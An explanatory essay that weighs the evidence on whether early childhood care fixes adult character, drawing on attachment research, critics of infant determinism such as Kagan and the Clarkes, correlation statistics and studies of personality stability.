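# How strong is the evidence that early experience fixes later character in humans?

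## What it would mean for early experience to fix character

Many people believe that the first years of life decide what kind of person someone becomes. Psychologists have argued about this idea for more than a century. Sigmund Freud, the behaviourist John B. Watson and John Bowlby, the founder of attachment theory, all gave early experience great weight. In the strongest version of the idea, experience in the first few years permanently fixes a person's character. Critics call this version infant determinism.

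Character here means a person's lasting dispositions to act, feel and choose, including moral ones such as honesty and self-control. Early experience mostly means the care, abuse or neglect a child receives from parents. Whether early experience fixes character can now be tested, because several research teams have followed groups of children from birth into middle age. But "fix" can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

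### Four claims in one word

Take an invented child, Nora. Her mother is calm and attentive when Nora is two, and at thirty Nora is an honest woman who keeps her temper. Anyone who thinks that the early care fixed her character has to accept four things:

1. Prediction: knowing about Nora's care at two improves a guess about what she is like at thirty.
2. Causation: with different care at two, she would have turned out differently.
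3. Special timing: care at two changed her more than the same care at twelve would have.
4. Irreversibility: nothing that happened to her later could have undone the effect.

Early care can predict adult character without causing it. Suppose Nora's mother is calm and attentive partly because of her genes, and Nora inherited those genes. Across thousands of such families, children who receive attentive care at two will tend to be even-tempered at thirty, even if the care has no effect. Nora might have turned out much the same if a short-tempered adoptive mother had raised her.

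Now suppose the care did shape Nora's character, but equally in every year until she left home. Care at age two would then have mattered no more than care in any other year. Mothers who are attentive to a toddler tend to be attentive to a teenager, so a researcher who measured care only at two would mistakenly attribute the effect of all those years to that one.

An early experience can have an unusually large effect on character and still be reversible. Suppose care at two counts for three times as much as care at twelve. Even if Nora's mother was cold and erratic when Nora was very young, an aunt who took her in at eight, or a good marriage at twenty-five, could still have made up the difference.

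Irreversibility is the hardest of the four to establish. A follow-up study can find an effect still present at age thirty, but the effect may have lasted only because nothing in those people's ordinary lives counteracted it. Psychologists have formal models for a less demanding question, whether the correlation between early care and later outcomes fades towards zero (the revisionist model) or levels off above it (the enduring-effects model). Even a correlation that levels off would not show how much a determined attempt at change could achieve.

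It also matters whether early experience or early character predicts later character. If shy three-year-olds become shy adults, something about them lasts, but that alone is no reason to think that experience caused it.

### What researchers measure in place of character

Philosophers have a demanding standard for what counts as a character trait. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes traits such as honesty as long-term dispositions that hold across a wide range of conditions. A woman who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers therefore does not have the virtue of honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses the philosopher John Doris's distinction between stability, which is acting the same way whenever the same kind of situation recurs, and consistency, which is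 acting the same way across different situations.

Researchers once seriously doubted that people have such traits. In 1928 Hartshorne and May reported that children's honesty in one situation correlated only about .20 with their honesty in another. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) argues that sceptics made too much of this, and cites newer work in which Meindl and colleagues had college students report on their own honesty, fairness and compassion over nine days. Students' averages in the two halves of the period correlated between .66 and .97. This is decent evidence that young adults differ consistently from one another, at least by their own account. It doesn't show how the differences arose, or whether anyone could have predicted them at age three.

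Long-running studies rarely measure anything this close to morality, and the most common stand-in is personality. Most researchers score people on five broad personality traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion). Conscientiousness overlaps with self-control, and agreeableness with kindness. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, justice, honesty and courage are missing, even from the narrower sub-traits. The sub-trait "altruism" captures less of morality than its name suggests. In a leading questionnaire, only one of its eight items is directly about helping, none is about motive, and one reads "Most people I know like me". Some psychologists now add a sixth dimension, honesty/humility, which covers more of morality.

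Researchers describe infants in terms of temperament, which *Not all babies are the same* defines, in line with current usage, as biologically based differences in reactivity and self-regulation that are visible early in life and that heredity, maturation and experience all influence. Reactivity is how quickly and strongly a baby responds, for instance with fear or anger, and how long the response lasts. Self-regulation is how the child dampens or steers that response. An older account, described in *Preschool Temperament as a Factor of Risk and Protection*, equates temperament with behavioural style, meaning how a child does things rather than what the child does. Temperament is not the same as moral character, since a fearful baby may grow into an honest or a dishonest adult. The part of temperament closest to moral character is probably effortful control, which includes focusing attention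 and noticing one's own errors. According to *How Does Adult Temperament Relate to ADHD Symptom Domains?*, it only begins to develop in the third year.

Attachment security is further still from character. It is how far a child relies on someone close for comfort and expects that person to respond. In *Practitioner Review*, a statement by 47 attachment researchers and practitioners, Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026) insist that attachment is part of a relationship, not a trait of the individual, though people often speak of "a securely attached child" as if it were a trait. The same child can be secure with her father and insecure with her mother. Security may well help a child become trusting or self-controlled, but it would then be a cause of character and has to be measured separately from it.

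Studies of early experience often measure later outcomes that are not specifically moral. One of the most important, the Minnesota Longitudinal Study of Risk and Adaptation, has followed mothers in poverty and their firstborn children from three months before birth until the children were about forty, according to *Insights into child abuse and neglect*. Its main outcomes include teachers' ratings of social competence, behaviour problems and school achievement. *Moral Character* distinguishes warmth from morality, since someone can be sociable and funny without being honest, or principled without being warm. A finding that early care predicts getting on well with classmates is therefore only indirect evidence about what kind of person the child will be.

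### How early is "early"

Studies of "early experience" cover such different age ranges that two of them may have no year of childhood in common. *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* draws on four observations of Minnesota mothers, made when their children were between 3 and 42 months old, in which observers rated maternal sensitivity, meaning how well a mother notices, reads and answers her child's signals. Raby, Roisman and colleagues (2019) studied the same families in *The Legacy of Early Abuse and Neglect for Social and Academic Competence*, but set the limit for early experience at five years.

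Other research covers experience much later in childhood. In one cohort of twins, mothers talked for five minutes about each child, first when the children were five and again when they were ten, and two raters scored the warmth in each recording from 0 to 5. *Violent experiences and neighbourhoods during adolescence* counts a high score at either age as high warmth during childhood. *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health* compares identical twins whose mothers spoke of them with different warmth at age ten. This comparison is a good way to test causation because the twins share their genes, but it provides no evidence about infancy in particular.

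Research on adversity defines "early" even more loosely. Remmers, Reijs and Hoebe (2024), in *Defining and distinguishing early life stress, trauma, adversity, toxic and chronic stress*, examined 124 reviews and found no agreed definition of "early life stress". Researchers typically used the term for anything before eighteen, and some included the mother's stress during pregnancy. *The Use of Linked Administrative Data* sorted studies of childhood adversity by the age at which it occurred, and 42 of them gave only "child" or "childhood". Such studies may be informative about growing up in hard circumstances, but they are close to useless as evidence that early experience has a special effect, because the harm could have come at two or at fifteen.

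### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on prediction comes as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing a child's early care doesn't help predict the outcome, at least by a straight-line rule, and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. In the Minnesota data, early maternal sensitivity correlated at .29 with teachers' ratings of social competence and at −.12 with the children's own reports of anxiety and low mood. Children who received more sensitive care therefore tended to report slightly fewer of these symptoms.

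Authors often square r and call the result (r² or R²) the "variance explained". Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. An R² of .15 means that predicting each person's outcome from early care, instead of guessing the average for everybody, reduces the average squared error by 15%. The typical error, in the outcome's original units, shrinks by only about 8%.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think that squaring correlations does more harm than good. They borrow an example in which someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates .447 with the winnings and the dime's .894, twice as much, as it should be, since a dime is worth two nickels. Squaring the figures gives 20% of the variance "explained" by the nickel and 80% by the dime, as if a dime were worth four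 nickels. So an r of .4 is twice as strong as an r of .2, and calling r = .30 "only 9%" makes it sound weaker than it is.

A more direct way to see what r means is to split children at the median, the midpoint that half of them exceed. If a child is in the better half on early care, how likely is she to be in the better half on the outcome? When both scores follow bell curves together (a bivariate normal distribution), the answer is

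1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula follows from geometry. If both scores are on a standard scale, the outcome is r times early care plus an independent remainder weighted by √(1 − r²). When care is plotted against the remainder, the children form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The children above the median on both care and outcome fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), so they make up 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π) of all children. Half of all children are above the median on care, so dividing that share by one half gives the formula.

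| r | r² | Chance of an above-median outcome after above-median early care |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | 53% |
| .17 | 3% | 55% |
| .30 | 9% | 60% |
| .39 | 15% | 63% |
| .60 | 36% | 70% |
| .90 | 81% | 86% |

Suppose we predict that a child in the better half early on will also be in the better half later. With r = .17, we would be right about 55 times in 100, and with r = .39 about 63 times, compared with 50 for a coin toss. In psychology, .39 is a strong result. Funder and Ozer call .30 large and warn that anything from .40 up is likely to be a gross overestimate. Yet at .39 the prediction would still be wrong for about 37 children in every 100. Even at r = .90, which no one should expect from a study of early care, it would be wrong for about one child in seven.

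(Some textbooks put the figure for r = .30 at 65%. That suits outcomes with only two values, such as alive or dead. For continuous scores cut at the median, Funder and Ozer give 50 + 100r/3 as a close approximation, which comes to 60.)

Outcomes are more predictable for children at the extremes than for those in the middle, but they are still uncertain. If a child's early care was two standard deviations below average, it was worse than that of about 98 children in 100. With r = .39, she still has about a one-in-five chance of ending up in the better half. With r = .17, her chance is more than one in three. This is why Opie and colleagues say that no one can use attachment research to predict with certainty how an individual child will develop. This uncertainty matters in family courts. As Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues (2021) observe in *Attachment Goes to Court*, a judge has to decide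 about one child using research that reports averages over many.

The same small correlation can be important across a population. Among 100,000 children, 50,000 have above-median care. At r = .17, about 27,700 of them will have above-median outcomes, compared with 22,300 of the other 50,000. If the whole correlation were causal (a big if), the gap of 5,400 people would be well worth a government's attention. Funder and Ozer add that small effects can build up over time, as a baseball player's slight edge at each turn at bat does over a season. I think that argument is weaker for any outcome measured at thirty, because most of the buildup has happened by then and r already includes it.

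Noisy measurement lowers the correlations in the table. If two tests each have a reliability of .70, a true correlation of .56 will show up as about .39. Any correlation in the table could also average over very different groups. Science News' *‘The Origins of You’ explores how kids develop into their adult selves*, a review of a book by four psychologists, describes a study in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which temperament at three clearly matched personality at eighteen for two groups that made up 18% of the sample, but only weakly for everyone else.

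### Records made at the time, and memories

Asking adults about their childhoods (the retrospective method) is far quicker than following infants for thirty years (the prospective method), but the two methods often identify different people. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies with 25,471 participants. Of the people with maltreatment on record from childhood, 52% did not report it as adults. Of the adults who did report it, 56% had no matching record. The two methods agreed for 76% of people, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because each method classifies most people as not maltreated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was .19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

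Memory is sometimes a better guide than that. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) compared long interviews about childhood, conducted with the Minnesota participants at 19 and 26, with evidence of abuse that the study had gathered from birth to 17. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was .56. Careful interviewing and unusually thorough records may each account for much of the improvement. Records also have gaps, because a good deal of abuse goes unnoticed, so a mismatch does not show that the adult is wrong.

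Prospective studies, which follow people from childhood, address two problems with looking back from adulthood. The first is that adults describe their childhoods after the outcome those childhoods are supposed to explain, so the outcome can affect what they recall, even if memory is generally reliable. Depression at thirty may lead someone to remember a colder mother than a happier sibling does, and remembered coldness would then correlate with depression even if the coldness hadn't caused it. The second is that a clinician who starts with troubled adults will find many bad childhoods but will never meet the people who had the same childhoods and did well.

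Following children forward deals with both problems. It does not rule out Nora's genes as an explanation, so a prospective correlation can show that early experience predicts later character without showing that it causes it. Following children forward can also separate the effects of early and later care only if researchers keep measuring care as the children grow. The Minnesota team recorded later parenting and other later experiences to test whether early experience had power "above and beyond later experience" (Sroufe, 2021, *The Legacy of the First 3 Years*). But according to *On the Broader Significance of Maternal Sensitivity*, there is still limited research on how later maternal sensitivity affects children's cognitive development once earlier sensitivity is held constant.

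## The argument for infant determinism and its critics

The argument for infant determinism has four steps. First, infants receive very different care, and that care changes them. Second, something inside the child, such as a buried wish, a habit or a brain circuit, carries the change into adult life. Third, only care in the first few years has this power. Fourth, nothing later can undo the result. Hardly anyone has defended all four steps for long. Freud, Watson and Bowlby, who usually get the credit for the argument, each allowed for more later change than their reputations suggest.

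The belief is older than psychology. Bowlby wrote in an essay on the roots of personality that some people had always known that the child is father to the man, but that nobody had investigated it scientifically before Freud. In *Predicting Individual Development*, Ann and Alan Clarke, two British psychologists who spent decades arguing against the idea, trace its modern form to three theories of the early twentieth century: one genetic, one psychoanalytic and one behaviourist. Each implied that a child's early characteristics would become fixed, and each was proposed before there was reliable evidence. The theories gave incompatible reasons, since heredity and upbringing can't both settle what a child will become, so their agreement is weak support for the belief.

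### Freud, Watson and Bowlby

*Early experience and the life path* (Clarke and Clarke, 1998) reports that Freud regarded the first five years as critical and that Watson thought the first two would make or mar a life.

In Freud's theory, a small child has wishes and fears that she cannot bear to acknowledge, so she pushes them out of awareness. They continue to influence her feelings and choices as an adult. This explains how an early conflict might last. Freud at first blamed real events for his patients' troubles, but he changed his mind. From then on, as Bowlby observed in *The role of attachment in personality development and psychopathology*, the emphasis was on fantasy. A child with devoted parents can have frightening fantasies too, so the theory is an odd basis for claims about parental care.

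Freud also made his living by treating adults, which would have been pointless if nothing could alter the effects of childhood. In a 1920 case study he conceded that although a life looks inevitable when an analyst traces it back from its outcome, nobody could have predicted that outcome from the start, because nobody knows in advance which influences will prove stronger.

In Watson's simpler theory, infants learn emotional reactions by association, so parents can control how a child develops by controlling those associations. He boasted that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor, a lawyer or a thief, but immediately admitted that he was going beyond his facts. But people learn by association at every age. In 1924 the psychologist Mary Cover Jones, with Watson's advice, cured a nearly three-year-old boy's fear of rabbits, partly by bringing a rabbit gradually closer while he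 ate. If training can remove a fear at that age, it is hard to see why all other early habits should be permanent.

Bowlby came closest to the full argument in his 1951 monograph *Maternal Care and Mental Health*. In *The making and breaking of attachment theory*, Tizard (2009) recounts that Bowlby believed a child must form a warm, continuous bond with a mother or permanent substitute between about 6 and 30 months. He thought that if the bond was missing or broken, the damage was severe and irreversible. Mothering that began after the age of two was almost useless, in his view, and the child would grow up psychopathic or at best "affectionless". His claim is about character and includes all four steps of the argument.

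Bowlby's evidence was thin. He relied heavily on his own study of 44 children his London clinic saw for stealing. He judged 14 of them affectionless, and 12 of those 14 had spent at least six months apart from their mothers before they were five. But he had started with children in trouble, so he could not tell how many separated children had turned out affectionate and honest. He also drew on studies of orphanages where children lacked much else besides a mother. Tizard, who had her first baby in the year the monograph came out, remembers professional women worrying that even part-time work would harm their children. Yet women in the north of England had worked full-time in the mills for generations, and psychopathy did not appear to be more common there.

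Bowlby later retracted most of this. In 1956, after studying children who had spent time in hospital when very young, he wrote that he and others had overstated the case. By the 1970s he was explaining the persistence of early experience through "internal working models", a child's expectations about how other people will treat her and how she will respond. These expectations are tentative at first, but a child who expects rejection may behave in ways that provoke it, and each rejection then strengthens the expectation. Early care can therefore have lasting effects without a critical period, and someone who repeatedly disconfirms the child's expectations might still change them. Bowlby withdrew his claim that there was a critical period, and in 1988 he called for a theory of "developmental pathways" in which inner and outer influences go on interacting throughout adult life. Tizard concludes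 that the public remembers his crude early theory rather than his later one.

### The campaign for the first three years

In the 1990s American campaigners revived the argument, using brain science instead of psychoanalysis. Kirkus Reviews lists the main efforts: two reports from the Carnegie Corporation, a White House conference in 1997 and *I Am Your Child*, a publicity campaign by Rob Reiner's foundation. Ellis, in *Parental Leave*, quotes Hillary Clinton's claim that the first three years "can determine whether children will grow up to be peaceful or violent citizens". British politicians followed. Guldberg, in *The deterministic myth of the ‘early years’*, a polemic against the movement, cites a government-commissioned report in which the Labour MP Frank Field says that a baby's brain is 80 per cent formed by the age of three. That figure is roughly right for brain size, but a child's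 brain can be near its adult size long before the child has settled habits of honesty or self-control.

The campaigners talked of windows of opportunity and wanted governments to spend money before the windows closed, but they did not usually say that change was impossible after age three. Their scientific case rested largely on synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In early childhood the brain forms far more of these than an adult has, and later prunes the excess. Campaigners took the years of rapid growth to be a critical period in which stimulation would wire the brain for life. They also cited an experiment in which the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first two months, and the cat never gained sight in that eye.

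John Bruer, who ran a foundation that funds brain research, answered them in *The Myth of the First Three Years* (1999). He disputed the idea of a special early window. He argued that the burst of synapses seems to follow a largely genetic timetable, since monkeys raised in darkness show it too. The kitten's visual system needs only ordinary light and patterns, which almost every kitten gets, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a very attentive mother does more for a child's brain than an average one. Rats moved to large cages full of objects grow extra synapses even as adults. Bruer later restated his case in *Empty windows of opportunity?*, where he calls such windows "at best only half of the developmental story", because experience goes on changing synapses throughout life. He adds that even where a window exists, parents and policymakers cannot yet learn from neuroscience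 what experiences to provide during it.

Bruer's criticism removes one argument that the timing of early experience is special. It cannot show that early care has no lasting effect on character, because only studies of people can settle that. His evidence from rats and monkeys is as far removed from human traits such as honesty as the campaigners' evidence from kittens. He worried that politicians who think only the first three years count would cut programmes for older children and adults.

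### What Kagan accepted and what he denied

Jerome Kagan, an American developmental psychologist, devoted a third of *Three Seductive Ideas* (1998) to infant determinism. Holdrege (1999), in *Seduced by Abstractions*, quotes his definition of it as the view that "some experiences during the first two years of life are preserved indefinitely". This is much weaker than the four-step argument, because an experience could leave a permanent trace and still have little influence on what someone is like at thirty. Under Kagan's definition, a psychologist who thinks early experience always leaves a trace but people can always change is an infant determinist. Some of the disagreement between Kagan and attachment researchers comes from this difference between preserving an experience and determining someone's character.

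Kagan put his case to therapists in *Bringing Up Baby* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2011), which divides attachment theory into three assumptions. He accepts that differences in care produce differences in an infant's bond with the caregiver, but considers it unproven that its effects last for many years and influence adult personality. He also doubts the Strange Situation, the standard test of the bond. In less than half an hour, a mother twice leaves her one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and returns. Observers call the child secure if she greets her mother or takes comfort from her, avoidant if she ignores her, and resistant if she stays upset or angry.

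Kagan accepts that serious neglect or abuse in the first year or two can do lasting harm. His argument concerns the more than 90% of infants who suffer neither. He wrote in 2011 that no study had observed mothers with their infants in a large sample from every social class, followed the children to age twenty, and shown that those with insensitive mothers usually became less happy adults when class and culture were held constant.

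Kagan's own counterexamples are weaker than this challenge. Under Mao, millions of Chinese infants lived in austere residential nurseries and saw their mothers irregularly. Kagan knows of no evidence that many became mentally ill, but he cites no study that looked for this. He also describes interviews by the psychologist Sarah Moskovitz with adults who had spent their infancy in a Nazi concentration camp, most of them without a stable relationship with a mother. None had killed themselves and only one had ever been arrested, which is hard to reconcile with Bowlby's 1951 forecast. But the group was small and had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show whether the same people would have been more trusting or less anxious after a better start.

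Kagan thinks social class matters more than early care. He imagines two teams predicting the personality and mental health of 5,000 thirty-year-olds, one knowing only their class in childhood and the other only their mothers' sensitivity and their early attachment. He is sure the first team would do far better. But this is a thought experiment, and even if class were the better predictor, early care could still have a real effect. Part of the influence of class may even come from its effect on care, if poverty makes it harder to be patient with a baby.

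He also doubts that sensitive mothering does much to make infants secure. Guldberg quotes his observation that about half of many studies found no significant link between the two. Counting studies this way can mislead, because if the true correlation were .25 and every study had 60 families, about half of them would miss the usual threshold of significance by chance. Kagan's count is therefore what one would expect if the effect were real but modest.

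Kagan, who mostly studied temperament, offered another explanation. Secure infants may be easy babies, which makes their mothers look sensitive. Sroufe and Siegel, in *The Verdict Is In*, reply that observers rate how a baby responds when her mother returns, not how much she cries when her mother leaves. A baby who screams but then takes comfort is rated secure, as is one who never cries but greets her mother warmly. This answers only part of the objection, since some babies may be hard to comfort by temperament. Their better answer is that dozens of studies have found that temperament does not predict attachment security.

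### Continuous care and sharp breaks

Ann and Alan Clarke had begun their attack on determinism much earlier, with *Early Experience: Myth and Evidence* (1976). They put their main argument most briefly in a letter to a newspaper, *Psychiatrists reply*, where they point out that most children receive much the same quality of care throughout childhood, "be it good, bad or indifferent". As in Nora's case, a correlation between early care and later character therefore can't show that the early care was the cause.

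More recent work supports the Clarkes. *On the Broader Significance of Maternal Sensitivity* covers the first fifteen years of life and finds that a mother's sensitivity later in childhood appears to matter as much as it does early on. The effects seem to last mainly because mothers' sensitivity stays consistent. The study mostly measured language and school achievement. Self-reliance was the outcome closest to character, so the study doesn't establish whether the same is true of honesty or kindness.

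The Clarkes proposed getting around the problem by studying children whose lives changed abruptly. If early experience fixes development, a child adopted by a good family after terrible early years should stay damaged. Instead, they say, such children make impressive recoveries. This is strong evidence against irreversibility, but it doesn't rule out smaller lasting effects, because a child can recover a great deal and still lag behind children who never suffered.

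They thought early experience mattered and called it a first step on a long path, but they denied that it settles the direction of the rest. *Predicting Individual Development* grants that some people stay constant in particular respects all their lives, and gives Mozart's music as the supreme example.

### Chance and present circumstances

Michael Lewis, another American developmental psychologist, went further in *Altering Fate: Why the Past Does Not Predict the Future* (1997). Lewis thinks that people adapt mainly to their current circumstances, and that illnesses, wars and chance meetings redirect lives in ways nobody could foresee from infancy. He therefore argues against the idea that something inside the child preserves the effects of early care. A well-loved infant who becomes a trusting adult may be trusting because people have kept treating her well.

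The Minnesota study, which supplies much of the evidence for lasting effects, also contains lives that fit Lewis's account. Sroufe (2021), one of its leaders, describes a boy he calls Mikel, who was securely attached and thriving through his early school years. Then his parents divorced bitterly, his father left with Mikel's siblings, and his mother died. As a teenager he was depressed and delinquent. In early adulthood he married a supportive woman, and at 26 he was one of the best fathers the team observed. His circumstances at each age explain a good deal of this. Sroufe, however, thinks Mikel's secure start helped him make use of the marriage, and a single case can't settle whether he or Lewis is right.

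Kagan once likened development to a tape recorder that is always recording, so that new experiences wipe out old ones. The Minnesota team compared children who had shown equally serious behaviour problems between the ages of three and five, some of whom had been securely attached as infants and some of whom had not. If later experience had wiped out the early difference, the two groups should have done equally well afterwards. But by the third grade, at about eight, the securely attached group had significantly fewer problems.

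The result is evidence against complete erasure, but weaker evidence than Sroufe suggests. Parents who gave good care in infancy may also have given better care at six, as the Clarkes would expect. Measurement error could also produce some of the gap. If securely attached children have fewer problems on average, those who score as badly as the other group at four are more likely to have had temporary difficulties or a harsh rater, and their later scores will tend to move back towards their own group's better average. The team required problems at three separate assessments, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

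### Looking for the same behaviour at every age

Sroufe, Coffino and Carlson gave a more general reply in 2010. Critics had relied on studies that found little continuity between infancy and later life. Sroufe and his colleagues argued that these studies missed continuity because they looked for the same behaviour at each age and used weak measures.

A child's attachment can stay secure while the behaviour that expresses it changes. A child who clung to her returning mother at 12 months may bring her a toy at 18 months, and observers can class both responses as secure. Sroufe and Siegel report that how much infants cry, smile or seek contact at 12 months is unrelated to how much they do so at 18 months, so comparing only those behaviours would miss this continuity. Behaviour can even appear to reverse. Avoidant infants look independent because they don't go to their mothers for comfort, but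 in the Minnesota study they later depended more on their teachers than secure infants did.

This reasoning is risky because if independence at one and dependence at five can both be signs of the same insecurity, a researcher could find continuity in almost any pair of behaviours. This criticism does not apply to the finding about teachers, because Bowlby had predicted it. Registering an analysis before running it offers similar protection, and *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure* did this with data from Minnesota and one other large study. It found that observed maternal sensitivity predicted later social and academic outcomes notably better than the Strange Situation did. This result partly supports each side. Kagan had reason to doubt the Strange Situation as a measure, and Sroufe was right that repeated observation of care can reveal links that a single short test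 misses.

The complaint about weak measures is also sound in principle, because noisy scores shrink correlations. So the 2010 reply is a fairly good answer to the claim that early care predicts nothing. It is a much weaker answer to the Clarkes, because better measures of early care will still correlate with later care and with the genes that parents and children share. It also doesn't answer Lewis's argument about chance, because even careful observation of an infant can't predict an accident at fifteen.

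### Size and duration

None of these attachment researchers now defends the full four-step argument. Sroufe says that change is always possible, but that it becomes harder the longer someone has followed a bad path. The second claim is about how long a pattern has lasted, so it would apply equally to one that began at age ten. Some other papers still use strong language about the early years. *Neuroscience of Object Relations in Health and Disorder*, a psychoanalytic paper, holds that the relationships of the first two to three years are the most influential, a claim about relative influence that is compatible with later change. *Emotional Brain Development*, a review of research on infants and toddlers, calls early bonding "critical", but it also cites a finding that securely attached infants were functioning less well at age three if their mothers had become insensitive in the meantime.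 *How the timing and quality of early experiences influence the development* (2010) focuses mainly on sensitive periods, but says that later experience also plays an important role in maintaining and elaborating the brain's early wiring.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how large the effect of early experience is. Sroufe and Siegel say that decades of studies support the idea that the earliest attachment is "perhaps the single most important influence on human development". The Minnesota correlations between sensitive early care and later outcomes do not establish that. To rank early care first, researchers would have to compare it with genes, later care, friends and social class in the same people.

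The other disagreement is about how long the effects of early care last. Kagan, the Clarkes, Bruer and Lewis support the revisionist model, in which the effects fade, while Sroufe and his colleagues support the enduring-effects model. *External childcare and socio-behavioral development in Switzerland* raises a third possibility in discussing nurseries, which is that small early differences might grow if a child who starts school with slightly better skills learns faster and gets further ahead each year. The paper describes the question of how long such early influences last as largely unanswered.

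## How much of a young child's personality lasts into adult life

People's rankings on personality traits change more in childhood than in adult life. Psychologists measure this with rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a trait at two ages, which they have calculated thousands of times. If the first few years settled a person's character, the rankings would hold from early childhood, and the most conscientious five-year-olds would still be among the most conscientious at fifteen and at fifty.

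### What rank order leaves out

Rank-order stability measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Personality Development* gives the example of three children who score 20, 40 and 60 on agreeableness, and 40, 60 and 80 as young adults. All three have become much more agreeable, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is a perfect 1.0.

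In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found that average personality changed about as much over a lifetime as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. They used eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. They also asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and the respondents thought that the Big Five personality traits change less than almost anything else on the list.

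Such shifts can't settle whether character is fixed early, since everyone could mature by the same amount and stay in the same order. Rank-order correlations can't answer this either, because an upbringing that made every child in a country more honest would not affect them.

A disposition can also last while the behaviour that expresses it changes, as attachment researchers argued in reply to their critics. In the case of temperament, babies who thrash about and cry when they meet something unfamiliar are more likely than others to become toddlers who hold back from strangers. *The centrality of temperament to the research domain criteria (RDoC)* treats the baby's reaction as a forerunner of the toddler's reticence.

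### The age at which people settle

The best-known estimates of stability come from Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000), which pooled 3,217 correlations from 152 studies. People's rank relative to others changes more over longer periods, so Roberts and DelVecchio adjusted every figure to the same interval, 6.7 years. The first column of numbers below gives their results. The second uses the median-split formula to convert each correlation into a chance, and the third estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error.

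| Age | Correlation over 6.7 years | Chance that someone above the median stays above it | Correlation without measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | .31 | 60% | .40 |
| College years | .54 | 68% | .69 |
| 30 | .64 | 72% | .82 |
| 50 to 70 | .74 | 77% | .95 |

A child in the more conscientious half of her age group has about a 60% chance of still being in that half nearly seven years later. Roberts and DelVecchio also found that temperament was less stable than adult personality traits.

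Researchers disagree about when stability stops rising. Roberts and DelVecchio put the plateau at about fifty. *Personality stability and change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies published since 2005, with 178,503 participants, and found little further rise after twenty-five. Stability may even fall late in life. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found a decline after fifty in Australian data, but a less consistent pattern in German data. Even the earliest estimate of the plateau, twenty-five, is some twenty years after the age at which infant determinists think character is settled. Adults can still change after a plateau, and there is early evidence that deliberate programmes can shift their traits.

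Someone arguing for the importance of the early years could cite a different meta-analysis, *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014). It combined 24 studies of twins and other siblings, some of whom were only a year old at the start, and estimated the stability of personality over about five and a half years. When Briley and Tucker-Drob fitted straight lines to separate age ranges, stability was close to zero in infancy (.09), rose to about .47 by age three, stayed there until fifteen, and rose again to about .72 at thirty.

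On this analysis, stability rises most steeply in the first three years, but at three it is still well below the adult level. If character were set by age three, a three-year-old's standing among her peers should predict her standing at eight about as well as a thirty-year-old's predicts hers at thirty-five. The steep early rise also depends on the choice of model. When Briley and Tucker-Drob fitted a smooth curve to the same data, stability rose only gently in those years, and it reached .55 at fifteen and .64 at thirty.

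### How measurement error hides stability

Even if no child's personality changed between five and twelve, the correlation between ratings at the two ages would be below 1, because the errors in the ratings differ from one occasion to the next. For example, a teacher might rate one child after a bad week and misjudge another.

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If errors are random, then

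observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability at the first age × reliability at the second)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities at the two ages gives an estimate of the true correlation. The average reliability in Briley and Tucker-Drob's studies was .78. If reliability is .78 at both ages, the square root is also .78, and a childhood correlation of .31 becomes .40. The last column of the table shows the correlation at every age, corrected in the same way.

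Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole difference in stability between children and adults. If true stability in childhood were .95, the corrected figure for people between 50 and 70, the reliability of the childhood measures would have to be about .33 to bring the observed correlation down to .31. Typical measures are much more reliable than that. In *Childhood Conscientiousness and Leukocyte Telomere Length 40 Years Later in Adult Women*, for example, teachers' ratings of children's conscientiousness had a reliability of .77.

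Some of the same children were rated again a year later, and the two ratings correlated at .53, or about .69 after correction for measurement error. *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019), a research blog post from Replication Index, reports one-year correlations above .9 for adults in studies that allow for such error. The comparison is slightly biased against the children because the .77 used in the correction reflects how well the items on the scale agree with one another. Two teachers may see the same child differently even if each is consistent, so part of the gap between .69 and .9 may come from a change of teacher. But measurement error would have to be far larger than estimated for the children's personalities to be as stable as those of adults.

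### Kagan's reactive babies

Jerome Kagan, the critic of infant determinism, spent thirty years studying differences visible in the first months of life. According to Harvard Gazette's *Often, we are what we were*, he observed how four-month-old babies reacted to unfamiliar experiences. About 20% moved vigorously and cried, and he called them high-reactive. He called the 40% who did the opposite low-reactive, and the remaining 40% fitted neither description. High-reactive babies tended to become timid, cautious children, while low-reactive babies tended to become outgoing and relatively fearless.

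Both temperaments predicted later personality only modestly. About 20% of infants are high-reactive, and *Behavioral inhibition in childhood predicts smaller hippocampal volume in adolescent offspring* reports that 15 to 20% of toddlers are markedly timid, but these similar proportions don't show that the same children are in both groups.

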